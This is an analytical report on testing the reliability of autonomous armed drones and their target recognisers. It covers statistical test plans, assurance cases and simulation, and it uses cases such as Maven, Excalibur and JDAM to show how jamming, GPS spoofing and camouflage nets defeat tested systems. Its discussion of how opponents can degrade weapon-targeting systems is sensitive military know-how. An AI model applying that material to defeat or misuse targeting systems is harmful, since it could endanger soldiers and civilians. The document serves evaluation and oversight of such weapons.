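On each test flight, the drone loses its radio link, comes across one vehicle and labels it. A wrong label counts as a failure. If the drone fails each flight independently with probability p, it passes n flights in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

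The buyer wants to reject drones whose failure probability is p or higher. Such a drone could still pass by luck, so the buyer has to decide how large a chance of this to accept. At a confidence level C, the chance must be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of flights:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

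To show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, the drone must complete 299 flights without a failure (ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up). Showing 99.9 per cent reliability at the same confidence takes 2,995 flights.

The same test result can support many different claims about reliability, depending on the confidence level. A technical report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gives the example of five passes in five tests, which support a claim of 55 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, or 87 per cent reliability with 50 per cent confidence. A contractor who claims 87 per cent reliability from such a result should therefore have to state the confidence level as well.

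A test that allows one failure has to be longer. The chance of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, is added to the left-hand side of the first inequality, and the test then takes 473 flights. All three plans below give a drone with 99 per cent reliability about a 5 per cent chance of passing, but they treat a better drone very differently:

| Failures allowed | Flights | Chance that a drone with 99.9% reliability passes |
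|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Testers have to choose a plan before they start. If they plan 299 flights, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, a drone with 99 per cent reliability has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing rather than 5 per cent.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of confidence describes how unlikely an unreliable system would be to pass. A drone that passes at 95 per cent confidence therefore does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. Suppose companies submit 100 designs, of which 90 fail on 1 per cent of flights and ten fail on 0.01 per cent. Four or five of the bad designs and nearly all of the good ones would complete 299 flights without failing, so almost a third of the designs that passed would be bad.

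These figures also cover only one set of conditions. If the buyer wants separate results for 12 combinations of weather and terrain, it needs 12 × 299 = 3,588 flights. Spreading the original 299 over all 12 would leave about 25 for each, enough to show only that the drone fails less than about 11 per cent of the time in conditions such as fog over woodland. If the developers also release a new model every month and no evidence carries over, the total rises to 43,056 flights a year, or 118 a day.

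### What the calculation assumes

Test flights count as separate trials only if their results are independent. Suppose the testers fly the drone ten times past each of 30 parked vehicles, and for each vehicle it gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The 300 flights then amount to only 30 trials, which, if all are successful, show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone fails less than 9.5 per cent of the time. Assessors can relax the assumption of independence if they allow for the dependence between tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses an assessor's degree of belief that the tests are correlated to work out which reliability claims are still justified.

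The drone also has to stay the same throughout. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that results from an earlier version of a learned component probably can't support a reliability claim about a new version, because nobody can explain how the model works. Zhao and colleagues describe a partial solution. If a simple safety subsystem without machine learning catches most dangerous failures, the failure rate of the whole vehicle may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. The drone's weapon-release check could serve as that subsystem, but only for attacks outside the marked area.

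Finally, testers have to sample vehicles, weather and terrain in the proportions the unit will meet, which is very difficult if an opponent chooses the conditions. When conditions change for ordinary reasons, some of the old evidence may still be useful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces a summer in the same city. In their example, difficult situations make up 14 per cent of driving in winter and 9 per cent in summer, so an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car is at least as safe in summer. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones.

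Winter test results are a poor substitute for summer ones, and they become a poorer substitute as they accumulate, because they cannot remove the assessor's remaining doubt about whether summer is really no worse. A drone unit moving from a quiet test range to a contested environment would have no grounds for being 90 per cent confident that the new conditions are no worse. The method also does not yet cover software updates.

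Testers also need to record the type of each failure. Four wrong labels in a log could mean four missed tanks or four civilian cars labelled as tanks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Some failures are also hard to recognise. If a self-driving car brakes and no collision follows, the safe outcome does not show that it needed to brake.

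### Failure rates too low to test

A test of 299 or even 2,995 flights is expensive but possible. If the drone can release a weapon by itself, the buyer may want evidence that it attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in a million encounters. That would take about 3 million flights without a failure, or 82 years at 100 flights a day.

Two papers made the general argument in 1993. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a typical aviation requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies of such a system at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

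Extrapolating from the way a program improves as engineers fix its bugs can still require impractically long testing. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli found that the trend would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. They allowed an exception for systems that seldom receive an input and can be tested much faster than they run. A system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The exception doesn't apply to a drone's recogniser, because it receives new images continuously.

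Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if an assessor knows only that a program has run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000.

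In tests of a command and control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. This is probably because the most frequent bugs were fixed early, leaving the rare ones.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, while recognising how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability that way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier conclusion but denied that they had ever set one numerical limit for all systems. They also objected to people citing their argument as a reason to certify software without showing that it met the required failure rate. In their view, if the evidence falls short, a buyer can openly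 lower the requirement, deploy the system with limited confidence, or not deploy it.

The argument therefore does not rule out testing the recogniser, for which 99 per cent might be an acceptable requirement, but it seriously weakens any claim that an armed drone will almost never attack the wrong vehicle.

### What simulation can replace

A computer may be able to simulate thousands of flights in a night. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible, but they thought the main doubt would then be about the testing software and the method for checking whether each result was correct.

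For the drone, the remaining doubt can be written as a sum. When the real drone fails, the simulated drone either fails in the same situation or passes. So

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulated pass but real failure)

More simulated flights can show that a drone very rarely fails in simulation, but measuring how often only the real drone fails takes real flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens in fewer than one in 1,000 flights, testers would have to repeat 2,995 real flights in the simulator and find no case where only the real drone failed. The same number of real flights without any failure would show, with the same confidence and no simulator, that the drone's overall failure rate is below one in 1,000.

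If the comparison stayed valid for later models, the testers could make the 2,995 flights once and run each month's new model in the simulator. This assumption is risky for learned components, because a new model may be affected by small differences between computer graphics and camera images that did not affect the old one.

Measurements of how closely simulated results match live ones would help settle this, but few have been published. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, compared recognition in video-game scenes with recognition in combat footage, and called for testers to quantify such differences and their effect on performance. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, reviewed the subject for the Department's operational test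 office. They found that engineers understood the basic methods for checking a simulation fairly well, but that it was much harder to estimate the uncertainty that comes from not knowing enough about the thing being simulated.

Simulation is easier to justify when testers use it to look for faults. If the simulated drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, they can park a tractor on the range and see whether the real drone makes the same mistake.

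### Using what is already known

Unlike the 299-flight rule, Bayesian methods use what the buyer knew before the test. An assessor starts with a probability that the drone is good and updates it as results come in. This starting belief may contain assumptions that nobody can justify, so Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for only a partial belief and then assume the worst case that fits it.

Suppose the developers were aiming for a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and the assessor believes with probability θ that they achieved it. In the worst case, a drone that met the target fails exactly 0.1 per cent of the time, and one that missed it fails just over 1 per cent of the time, the most the buyer will accept. After n flights without a failure, the probability that the drone is acceptable is at least

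θ × 0.999ⁿ / [θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ]

The number of flights needed to bring this to 95 per cent depends heavily on θ:

| Belief before the test that the drone met its target | Flights without a failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 479 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

One source of θ is the developers' record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successful recognisers would therefore justify 80 per cent confidence in the next, and eight would justify 90 per cent, provided that all of them resembled the new one. There is no agreed way to measure that resemblance for software.

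An assessor might also look at how carefully the developers worked. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes checklists for scoring the development process, and testers would use the results to plan their tests. For example, testers who learn that nobody has defined the hardware's limits would test the hardware until it fails. Using the score to plan tests seems better than turning it into a value of θ, since there is little evidence on how often a well-run project produces a reliable recogniser.

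#### Stopping early

In a sequential test, testers review the results after every flight and decide whether to accept the drone, reject it or continue testing. They might calculate how probable the results would be if the drone were 99.9 per cent reliable and if it were 99 per cent reliable, and stop when one probability is 19 times the other. This keeps the risk of rejecting a drone with the higher reliability, and of accepting one with the lower, at roughly 5 per cent each. A fixed-length test would need 628 flights to keep both risks that low.

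With this rule, the testers accept the drone after 326 flights if it has not failed, and the better drone has a 72 per cent chance of passing at that point. One failure extends the test to 581 flights and two extend it to 837. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, from a British defence manual, describes the same trade-off, in which good equipment finishes testing sooner on average but the longest possible test is longer.

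#### Evidence from supervised use

Supervised flights can also count as trials. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) compares this with the training of junior doctors. A unit first uses only the least risky function, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with riskier ones. The drone could fly as a camera with its link working and record each vehicle it would have attacked. Forty drones making five such flights a day, each past one vehicle, would reach 2,995 trials within 15 days.

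Someone would still have to establish what each vehicle actually was. The flights would also provide little evidence about performance under jamming, because an operator can supervise only while the link works.

### What the test data cover

The number of trials matters less if they all use the same kind of picture. Testers of ordinary software often measure line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, and branch coverage, the share of its possible choices that the tests take. Seif and colleagues consider both inadequate for machine learning. The recogniser's code does much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a test with one photograph of an empty field might bring line coverage close to 100 per cent, even though the recogniser had not been tested on any pictures of tanks.

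One alternative is to measure coverage inside the network. Seif and colleagues describe DeepXplore, which counts how many of the network's units the test images have activated and searches for images that activate more. This can expose unusual behaviour, but a set of images could activate every unit without including any tanks under nets.

Data coverage measures how much of the expected range of conditions a set of images includes. Suppose the testers list four kinds of weather, three terrains, eight vehicle types, three kinds of cover and three times of day. These make 864 full combinations and 167 pairs, such as snow with a camouflage net. If the test images include 140 of the pairs, pairwise coverage is 84 per cent, and the testers can identify the 27 that are missing. They can do the same for the training images to find pairs that would be new to the recogniser. Freeman and colleagues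 developed measures of this kind for a network that classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time.

A pair counts as covered even if it appears in only one image and the recogniser got that image wrong. Coverage therefore shows only that some evidence exists, and the sample-size formula is needed to work out how much is enough. No program could run enough tests for every combination, since showing 99 per cent reliability separately for all 864 would take 258,336 flights.

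The list of factors may also leave out one that matters. Seif and colleagues built a system that finds people and vehicles in drone video, and mapped where in the picture it made mistakes. Most of the missed and wrong detections were near the edges. A tester who had listed only weather, terrain and vehicle types would have had no reason to check whether errors depended on position in the picture.

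The contractor often owns the training data, so government testers may not be able to measure its coverage. Seif and colleagues suggest that contractors share summaries, such as the map of mistakes, when they cannot share the images.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

The buyer now has flight results, simulations, proofs and development records about different parts of the drone. An assurance case sets out how they combine to support one claim. For an armed version, the claim might be that the drone attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the non-enemy vehicles it meets while being jammed in daylight over farmland.

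Testing this directly would take 2,995 flights. To avoid that, the developers add a heat sensor with a simple rule, and the drone may attack only if the recogniser and the heat check agree. The case has four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The recogniser labels fewer than 1% of non-enemy vehicles as enemy ones | 299 flights past such vehicles without this mistake |
| The heat check blocks more than 90% of those mistakes | 29 staged mistakes, all blocked |
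| The weapon cannot fire unless both agree | A machine-checked proof about the flight controller |
| The drone runs the software that the testers flew | An automatic comparison before each take-off |

If the recogniser makes a mistake less than 1 per cent of the time and the heat check misses less than 10 per cent of those mistakes, the drone attacks the wrong vehicle less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The flights and the staged mistakes each support their sub-claim with 95 per cent confidence, so the buyer can be at least 90 per cent confident that both are true.

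A reviewer then finds out how the testers staged the 29 mistakes. They parked ordinary cars in front of the heat sensor and sent it a false "tank" label. The recogniser's real mistakes are more likely to involve vehicles that resemble tanks, such as a tracked excavator with a long arm, which also has a large hot engine. If the heat check blocks only half of these mistakes, the drone could attack the wrong vehicle up to 0.5 per cent of the time, five times the limit.

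The second sub-claim has lost its support, so the main claim is no longer supported either. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are harder for every team, so the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and using several of them helps much less than it would if they failed independently.

Engineers call an objection like the reviewer's a defeater. To answer it, the testers would have to try the heat check on 29 of the recogniser's real mistakes. If the recogniser makes one mistake per 100 vehicles, collecting 29 would take about 2,900 flights, almost as many as the direct test requires. The testers could find mistakes faster among vehicles that look like tanks, or they could reduce the claim to one wrongful attack in 100, which the 299 flights already support.

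#### The Department's framework and AMLAS

A 2025 framework by Kapusta and colleagues describes how a military program could build such a case for a system that uses AI. It draws on a process that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published in 2024. In the first phase, the program describes the system, defines its claims and decides what evidence it will need. It then tests and improves the system until the people responsible accept the case. After fielding, the program monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals and after major changes.

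The case has the advantage of combining reviews that different offices normally carry out separately. Otherwise, cybersecurity testers might check the drone's radio and safety engineers its weapon, while nobody checks whether a painted pattern could make the recogniser choose the wrong target. But the framework does not specify how reliable a system must be, how to test it or who should do the work, so one program could follow it with 30 flights and another with 3,000. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs will need more detailed guidance to use it.

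Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York that concentrates on the learned component. Developers build an argument for each stage, from safety requirements and training data to verification and deployment. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US Navy combine AMLAS with ratings of how rigorously the developers worked. Commanders could then use the resulting assurance case to decide whether a system suits a particular mission. A commander sending the drone to wooded hills would ask whether the training images included such terrain and, if not, whether other evidence makes up for the gap.

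#### Confirmation bias

Critics object that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The people who write the case usually want the system accepted, and the format requires them to argue for acceptance. Under the framework of Kapusta and colleagues, a program keeps assessing and improving the system until it is accepted. This is sensible when the improvements work, but a drone with 99 per cent reliability that takes the 299-flight test ten times, with ineffective changes between attempts, has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. A case that cites only the successful attempt would look as good as one for a drone that passed the first time.

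The buyer can guard against this by requiring the case to list every attempt, including the failures. Reviewers from outside the program who are assigned to find defeaters also help. In the drone's case, someone had to ask how the testers staged the 29 mistakes, and the developers had little reason to bring it up.

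## What jamming, deception and unfamiliar conditions do to a tested system

The flight results in the drone's assurance case come from tests in which the testers positioned the vehicles and chose what weather to fly in. In combat, the enemy decides where to put its tanks, how to cover them and when to start jamming. A recogniser can then perform far worse than it did in testing, even with the same software.

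### Harsh and contested environments

Snow, dust and hills make an environment harsh. It becomes contested when an opponent interferes on purpose, and much of the drone can fail in either way:

| Part of the drone | Harsh environment | Contested environment |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | A hill blocks the signal | A jammer drowns the signal |
| Satellite navigation | Dense trees weaken reception | A transmitter sends false satellite signals |
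| Camera image | Snow covers a tank | The crew covers it with a net, or parks a decoy nearby |
| Software | A bug stops a program | An intruder alters the program |

Testers can look up how many foggy days a region has, and that number stays the same whichever target recogniser the Department buys for its drones. But an enemy commander who notices that tanks under nets survive will put nets on the rest. The number of netted tanks then depends on how badly the recogniser handles nets, so records from before the drones arrived are a poor guide to how many they will face.

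Some of the Department's testers assess a system's robustness to natural disturbances separately from its resilience to deliberate attacks. Jane Pinelis of the Department's AI office described this practice at a 2022 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). The resilience tests also measure how well the system detects attacks and recovers from them. A recogniser that works well in snow may have no resilience to decoys.

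### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training or test data and those met in use. It can happen without an opponent. Training adjusts the recogniser's parameters to use whatever helps separate the labelled pictures. If every tank in those pictures stands on pale sand, the recogniser may rely partly on the contrast between dark metal and pale ground. That contrast disappears in a forest, so the recogniser may miss a tank whose shape is clear to a person.

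Project Maven's models performed much worse outside the desert. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the project, their success rate dropped from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent against green jungle in the Philippines. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told The Wire China that detection scores also fell in Ukraine in 2022, to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not identify tanks that had lost their turrets, so analysts couldn't use them to assess battle damage.

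Training on more snowy pictures can help a recogniser find tanks in snow. For a tank without a turret, someone must also decide whether it counts as a tank before anyone can label the pictures.

#### Maven and human analysts

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to a March 2026 summary in Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility.

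These figures are out of date, since developers have retrained the models many times. They were also hard to interpret when new. People find tanks harder to see in a snowstorm too, so the 30 per cent should be compared with a human score in the same weather, but the published comparison gives only an overall human score. Manson says that Maven's team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline, so the 84 per cent may come from a later or narrower test. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, describes work to bring its models up to human performance or beyond, but gives no accuracy figures.

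#### An algorithm that was confidently wrong

In 2021 Air Force general Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental target recogniser. Its original data came from a sensor looking at a single missile from an oblique angle. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the recogniser was right about 25 per cent of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report in Defense One.

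The 90 per cent in that title was the algorithm's own confidence, not a success rate measured in a test. If the recogniser had labelled 100 objects with 90 per cent confidence, a user would have expected ten mistakes and found 75. A rule that let the drone attack only when the recogniser was at least 80 per cent confident would therefore have blocked very few of those mistakes.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failure, and it comes from one experimental program. But it is a clear example of why a confidence score cannot replace a test under the new conditions. Pinelis described a check that might have given some warning. It calculates how far a new input lies from everything in the training data, and an overhead view would probably have been far from the oblique ones.

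### From the average to the worst case

The conditions that gave Maven trouble in the Philippine jungle were natural. An opponent who wants to defeat a recogniser can do more damage by deliberately making the conditions it handles worst more common.

Suppose the drone's recogniser labels 97 per cent of vehicles correctly in 95 per cent of the conditions the testers expect. In the other 5 per cent, where nets cover the vehicles, it is right only 40 per cent of the time. Its test score will be about

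0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94

The enemy then hands out nets until they cover 80 per cent of the vehicles the drone meets. The same recogniser now scores

0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.51

More generally, if condition i makes up a share w(i) of the vehicles and the recogniser's accuracy there is a(i), its overall accuracy is

w(1)a(1) + w(2)a(2) + … + w(k)a(k)

Testers estimate this sum using the shares they expect. An opponent who could choose the shares freely would put all the weight on the condition with the lowest accuracy, so the worst case is the smallest a(i), which is 40 per cent for this drone.

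A program office that looks only at the average may also choose the wrong improvement. Update A makes the recogniser slightly better in the open, and Update B makes it much better under nets:

| Version | Accuracy in the open | Accuracy under nets | Score with 5% nets | Score with 80% nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 97% | 40% | 94.2% | 51.4% |
| Update A | 99% | 40% | 96.1% | 51.8% |
| Update B | 97% | 70% | 95.7% | 75.4% |

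Update A wins on the test and is almost worthless against the nets.

Reporting results separately for each condition would expose the problem, but only if testers collect enough difficult examples. In a set of 1,000 images with the expected mix, 50 would show netted vehicles. If the recogniser got 20 of those right, its true accuracy under nets could plausibly be from 26 to 54 per cent. With 500 netted images and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 36 to 44 per cent. Testers should therefore include far more netted vehicles than they expect the drone to meet.

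Testers can plan trials only for conditions they have thought of. Suppose a drone's target recogniser has a single weakness, a pattern of camouflage net that always defeats it, and that this pattern turns up on one test flight in 1,000. The drone would still have a 74 per cent chance of completing, without a failure, the 299 flights that support a claim of 99 per cent reliability. An enemy who discovered the pattern could make the recogniser fail every time. The enemy could find it without a copy of the recogniser, by trying several kinds of cover and seeing which tanks survived.

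Camouflage already has a large effect on automatic targeting in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because they were all camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but he had little commercial reason to understate the success rate. He thought automatic targeting would work in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. Air Force Times also carried the article in March 2026.

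### What jamming did to satellite-guided weapons

The fullest record of an opponent adapting to a tested weapon concerns GPS guidance, which involves no machine learning. Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates the crew enters before firing. According to Kyiv Post, an inertial navigation system tracks the shell's movement in flight, and GPS signals correct its estimate of its position. A jammer can drown out those signals. In spoofing, a transmitter sends false signals, so the shell steers by a wrong position.

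Inertial navigation can keep a weapon accurate for a while without GPS, but its errors grow over time. If an instrument misreads acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.01 × t² metres. That is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A shell that loses GPS near the end of its flight may still land close to its target, but a drone that flies on for ten minutes needs another way to find its position.

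Spoofing could also defeat the drone's rule against releasing a weapon outside a marked area. If a false signal shifted the drone's calculated position by 500 metres, the flight controller would apply its proven rule to an area displaced by 500 metres on the ground.

#### Excalibur before and after Russian jamming

The Army ran Excalibur's operational test in Arizona in early 2014. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* reports that the shell achieved the required accuracy with and without GPS jamming. Half of the shells landed within 2 metres of the aim point, against a requirement of 10 metres, and reliability was 97 per cent, against a requirement of 90 per cent. The published summary does not give the strength of the jamming.

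More than half of the Excalibur shells fired in Ukraine in early 2023 hit their targets. Within months the share fell below 10 per cent, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post described in May 2024. The assessments attributed the fall to Russian jamming, and Ukraine stopped using the shell. Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official, told a House subcommittee that the rate had dropped from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024), citing Jack Watling, a researcher at the London defence institute RUSI.

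The two accounts disagree about the starting rate and the speed of the fall. The Ukrainian assessments also warned that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that observers missed many of the impacts. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody could explain why. Jamming may therefore not account for the whole decline, but poor records alone cannot explain a fall from more than half to less than a tenth.

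#### A patch and a second decline

The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, followed a similar course. Ukraine began using it in February 2023 and surprised the Russians, but success rates dropped within weeks, with bombs missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance in May. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and hit rates reached a low in July, though they were above 60 per cent for much of the year. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* reports that both JDAM and Excalibur were hitting their targets again after Ukraine adapted its technique.

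Some weapons performed much better. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39 small-diameter bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets, according to the same Ukrainian assessments. The British Storm Shadow missile has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Ukrainian officials considered the missile less susceptible to jamming.

### Years without an attacker

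The Army approved full production of the tested Excalibur shell in June 2014, about eight years before the shell encountered heavy Russian jamming. Units had used earlier versions effectively in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to combat reports that DOT&E reviewed for its 2014 assessment. Their opponents in those wars could not jam GPS as Russia could.

The 2025 National Academies committee warned that defence software may run for years before anyone attacks it. By then the armed forces may own thousands of missiles with the same flaw. A long record of trouble-free use is therefore much weaker evidence of security for a missile than for a web browser, which attackers probe every day.

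Testers can play the opponent. The committee cited a 2018 GAO report in which testers took control of weapon systems "relatively easily" and mostly without detection. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, written in early 2025, says that realistic conditions in operational tests routinely reveal new vulnerabilities. The F-35 program also used a simulator to create scenarios with more threats than it could arrange in open-air tests. But a test team normally works for a few weeks with equipment it already has, while an enemy can spend months building a new jammer.

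Keeping a system hidden until war still has an advantage, because an opponent can't study a weapon it has never seen. The JDAM's first weeks show how valuable surprise can be. Patt estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine stayed at peak effectiveness for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. A military that hides a system gets those two weeks, but has to learn about the system's weaknesses during the fighting.

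### Drone trials in 2025

US companies have been testing their drones against live jamming in Ukraine. Chris Bonzagni, a consultant who helps them do it, told C4ISRNET that Ukrainian teams have access to test ranges and "just do reps and reps and reps" (*Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, 2025). Repetition matters because a jammer that fails to stop a drone on one flight may succeed after a change of frequency or position.

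The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, held its own drone trial in Alaska in the summer of 2025. One long-range drone scanned the ground for a target it had been programmed to recognise, dived, and landed about 24 metres from it. Stockman's *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* also describes a drone that nose-dived at launch and another that crashed into a mountain. DroneXL's *US drones stumble in Alaska* (2025) attributes failures in the trial to jamming that disrupted the drones' navigation. Trent Emeneker, an official at the unit, said the results were "not what I would have hoped for" but that it was too early to write off the effort.

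A handful of crashes can't establish a failure rate, and a nosedive at launch may have nothing to do with jamming. The drone that missed by 24 metres may have identified the wrong object, misjudged its own position or steered badly, and each fault would need a different repair. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025), a first-hand report, called the trial an incomplete snapshot of the industry's readiness.

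The Navy's drone boats had accidents without any enemy interference. During a test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software. In November, Reuters reported that two Altius drones made by Anduril had failed in Air Force tests.

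Onboard target recognition has also been difficult. In March 2026, Manson said on the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones she had investigated (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Maven team had collected many images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that its algorithm could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Getting such algorithms onto many types of drone proved harder, partly because suppliers delivered the algorithms late and some companies preferred their own. On boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking.

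These trials used prototypes and were meant partly to find faults, so they are weak evidence of what the drones will eventually be able to do. But they give a buyer little reason to assume that a system that works in calm conditions is nearly ready for contested ones.

### What the drone loses with its link

Jamming is one of the Department's main reasons for letting a drone decide by itself, but it also removes several of the ways people would notice the drone deciding badly.

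Suppose the operator corrects four out of five wrong labels while the link works. With the expected mix of vehicles, the recogniser gets about 6 per cent of labels wrong, and 1.2 per cent stay wrong after the operator's check. Jamming the link removes the check, so the error rate returns to 6 per cent. If nets also cover 80 per cent of the vehicles, it rises to 49 per cent, about 40 times the rate with an operator and few nets.

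An enemy is likely to use jammers and nets to protect the same valuable tanks, so a planner who treats the two as unrelated will probably underestimate how often flights meet both. If each affected 30 per cent of flights, the planner would expect 9 per cent to meet both, but the figure could be as high as 30 per cent.

Losing the link also makes it harder for developers to learn from the software's mistakes. Developers of self-driving cars can save recordings of moments when the driver and the software disagreed, because those are likely to contain errors. A jammed drone has no operator connected to provide that comparison, and if it attacks, it destroys its camera and any recordings it has not sent. The drones that return may have had easier flights, so developers who train software on their recordings could learn least about the conditions that defeated the others.

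Model updates have to reach forward units from distant data centres. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that these units would probably need their own computers to maintain and test models, and people taught to retrain them in poor conditions. The committee knew of no commercial product that met the Air Force's needs. Retraining near the front would reduce dependence on the data centres, but different units could end up with different recognition models, each with its own test record.

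Jamming may also cut the drone off from outside information. While connected, it can receive a warning that refugees have entered the area or that a friendly unit has moved. Once jamming starts, it has only the last message it received. According to the Belfer Center, China has systems that deceive GPS receivers about their location, so the drone could also lose reliable navigation.

The difficulty is greatest when the drone must search for a target itself instead of following one a person has chosen. The Department's test office connects the two problems in *Autonomous Systems*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. *Autonomous Systems* describes planned guidance on "removing human operators" and on systems that act independently in contested environments.

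Some planners think the risk is more acceptable at sea. Manson has heard the argument that commercial ships would have time to leave a declared war zone, so an algorithm would only need to detect that something was there. That makes recognition easier, but it depends on every civilian having left. A fishing boat with a broken radio could miss the warning and stay, and a drone without a communications link could not refer the sighting to a person.

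### Limits on the opponent

An enemy can't always create the worst conditions. Nets cost money and take time to put up, and a tank under one can't easily fight or drive. A jammer gives away its position by transmitting. Ukrainian forces have sometimes attacked known jammers with drones before firing rockets, and this has worked in some cases.

The calculation can include these limits. If the enemy has enough nets for only 30 per cent of its vehicles, the recogniser scores 80 per cent. Its score drops below 85 per cent once nets cover about 21 per cent of the vehicles. A buyer can then ask intelligence analysts whether the enemy could supply that many nets, which is easier to estimate than how the recogniser will perform in combat.

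The drone can also be useful without hitting anything if it forces the enemy to keep its tanks hidden and stationary. This helps a commander who wants to slow an advance, but it does little to reassure a buyer worried about civilian vehicles. The enemy loses nothing when the drone attacks a civilian lorry by mistake, and may even benefit.

### Conventional weapons degrade too

Excalibur's decline shows that an opponent can defeat a weapon with no learned component. A weapon that uses machine learning should therefore be compared with the other weapons a unit could use in the same place, not rejected just because its performance falls in a contested environment. If a jammed GPS-guided shell hits 10 per cent of the time and a drone with an imperfect recogniser hits 50 per cent, the drone may well be the better choice against a target that a person has already identified.

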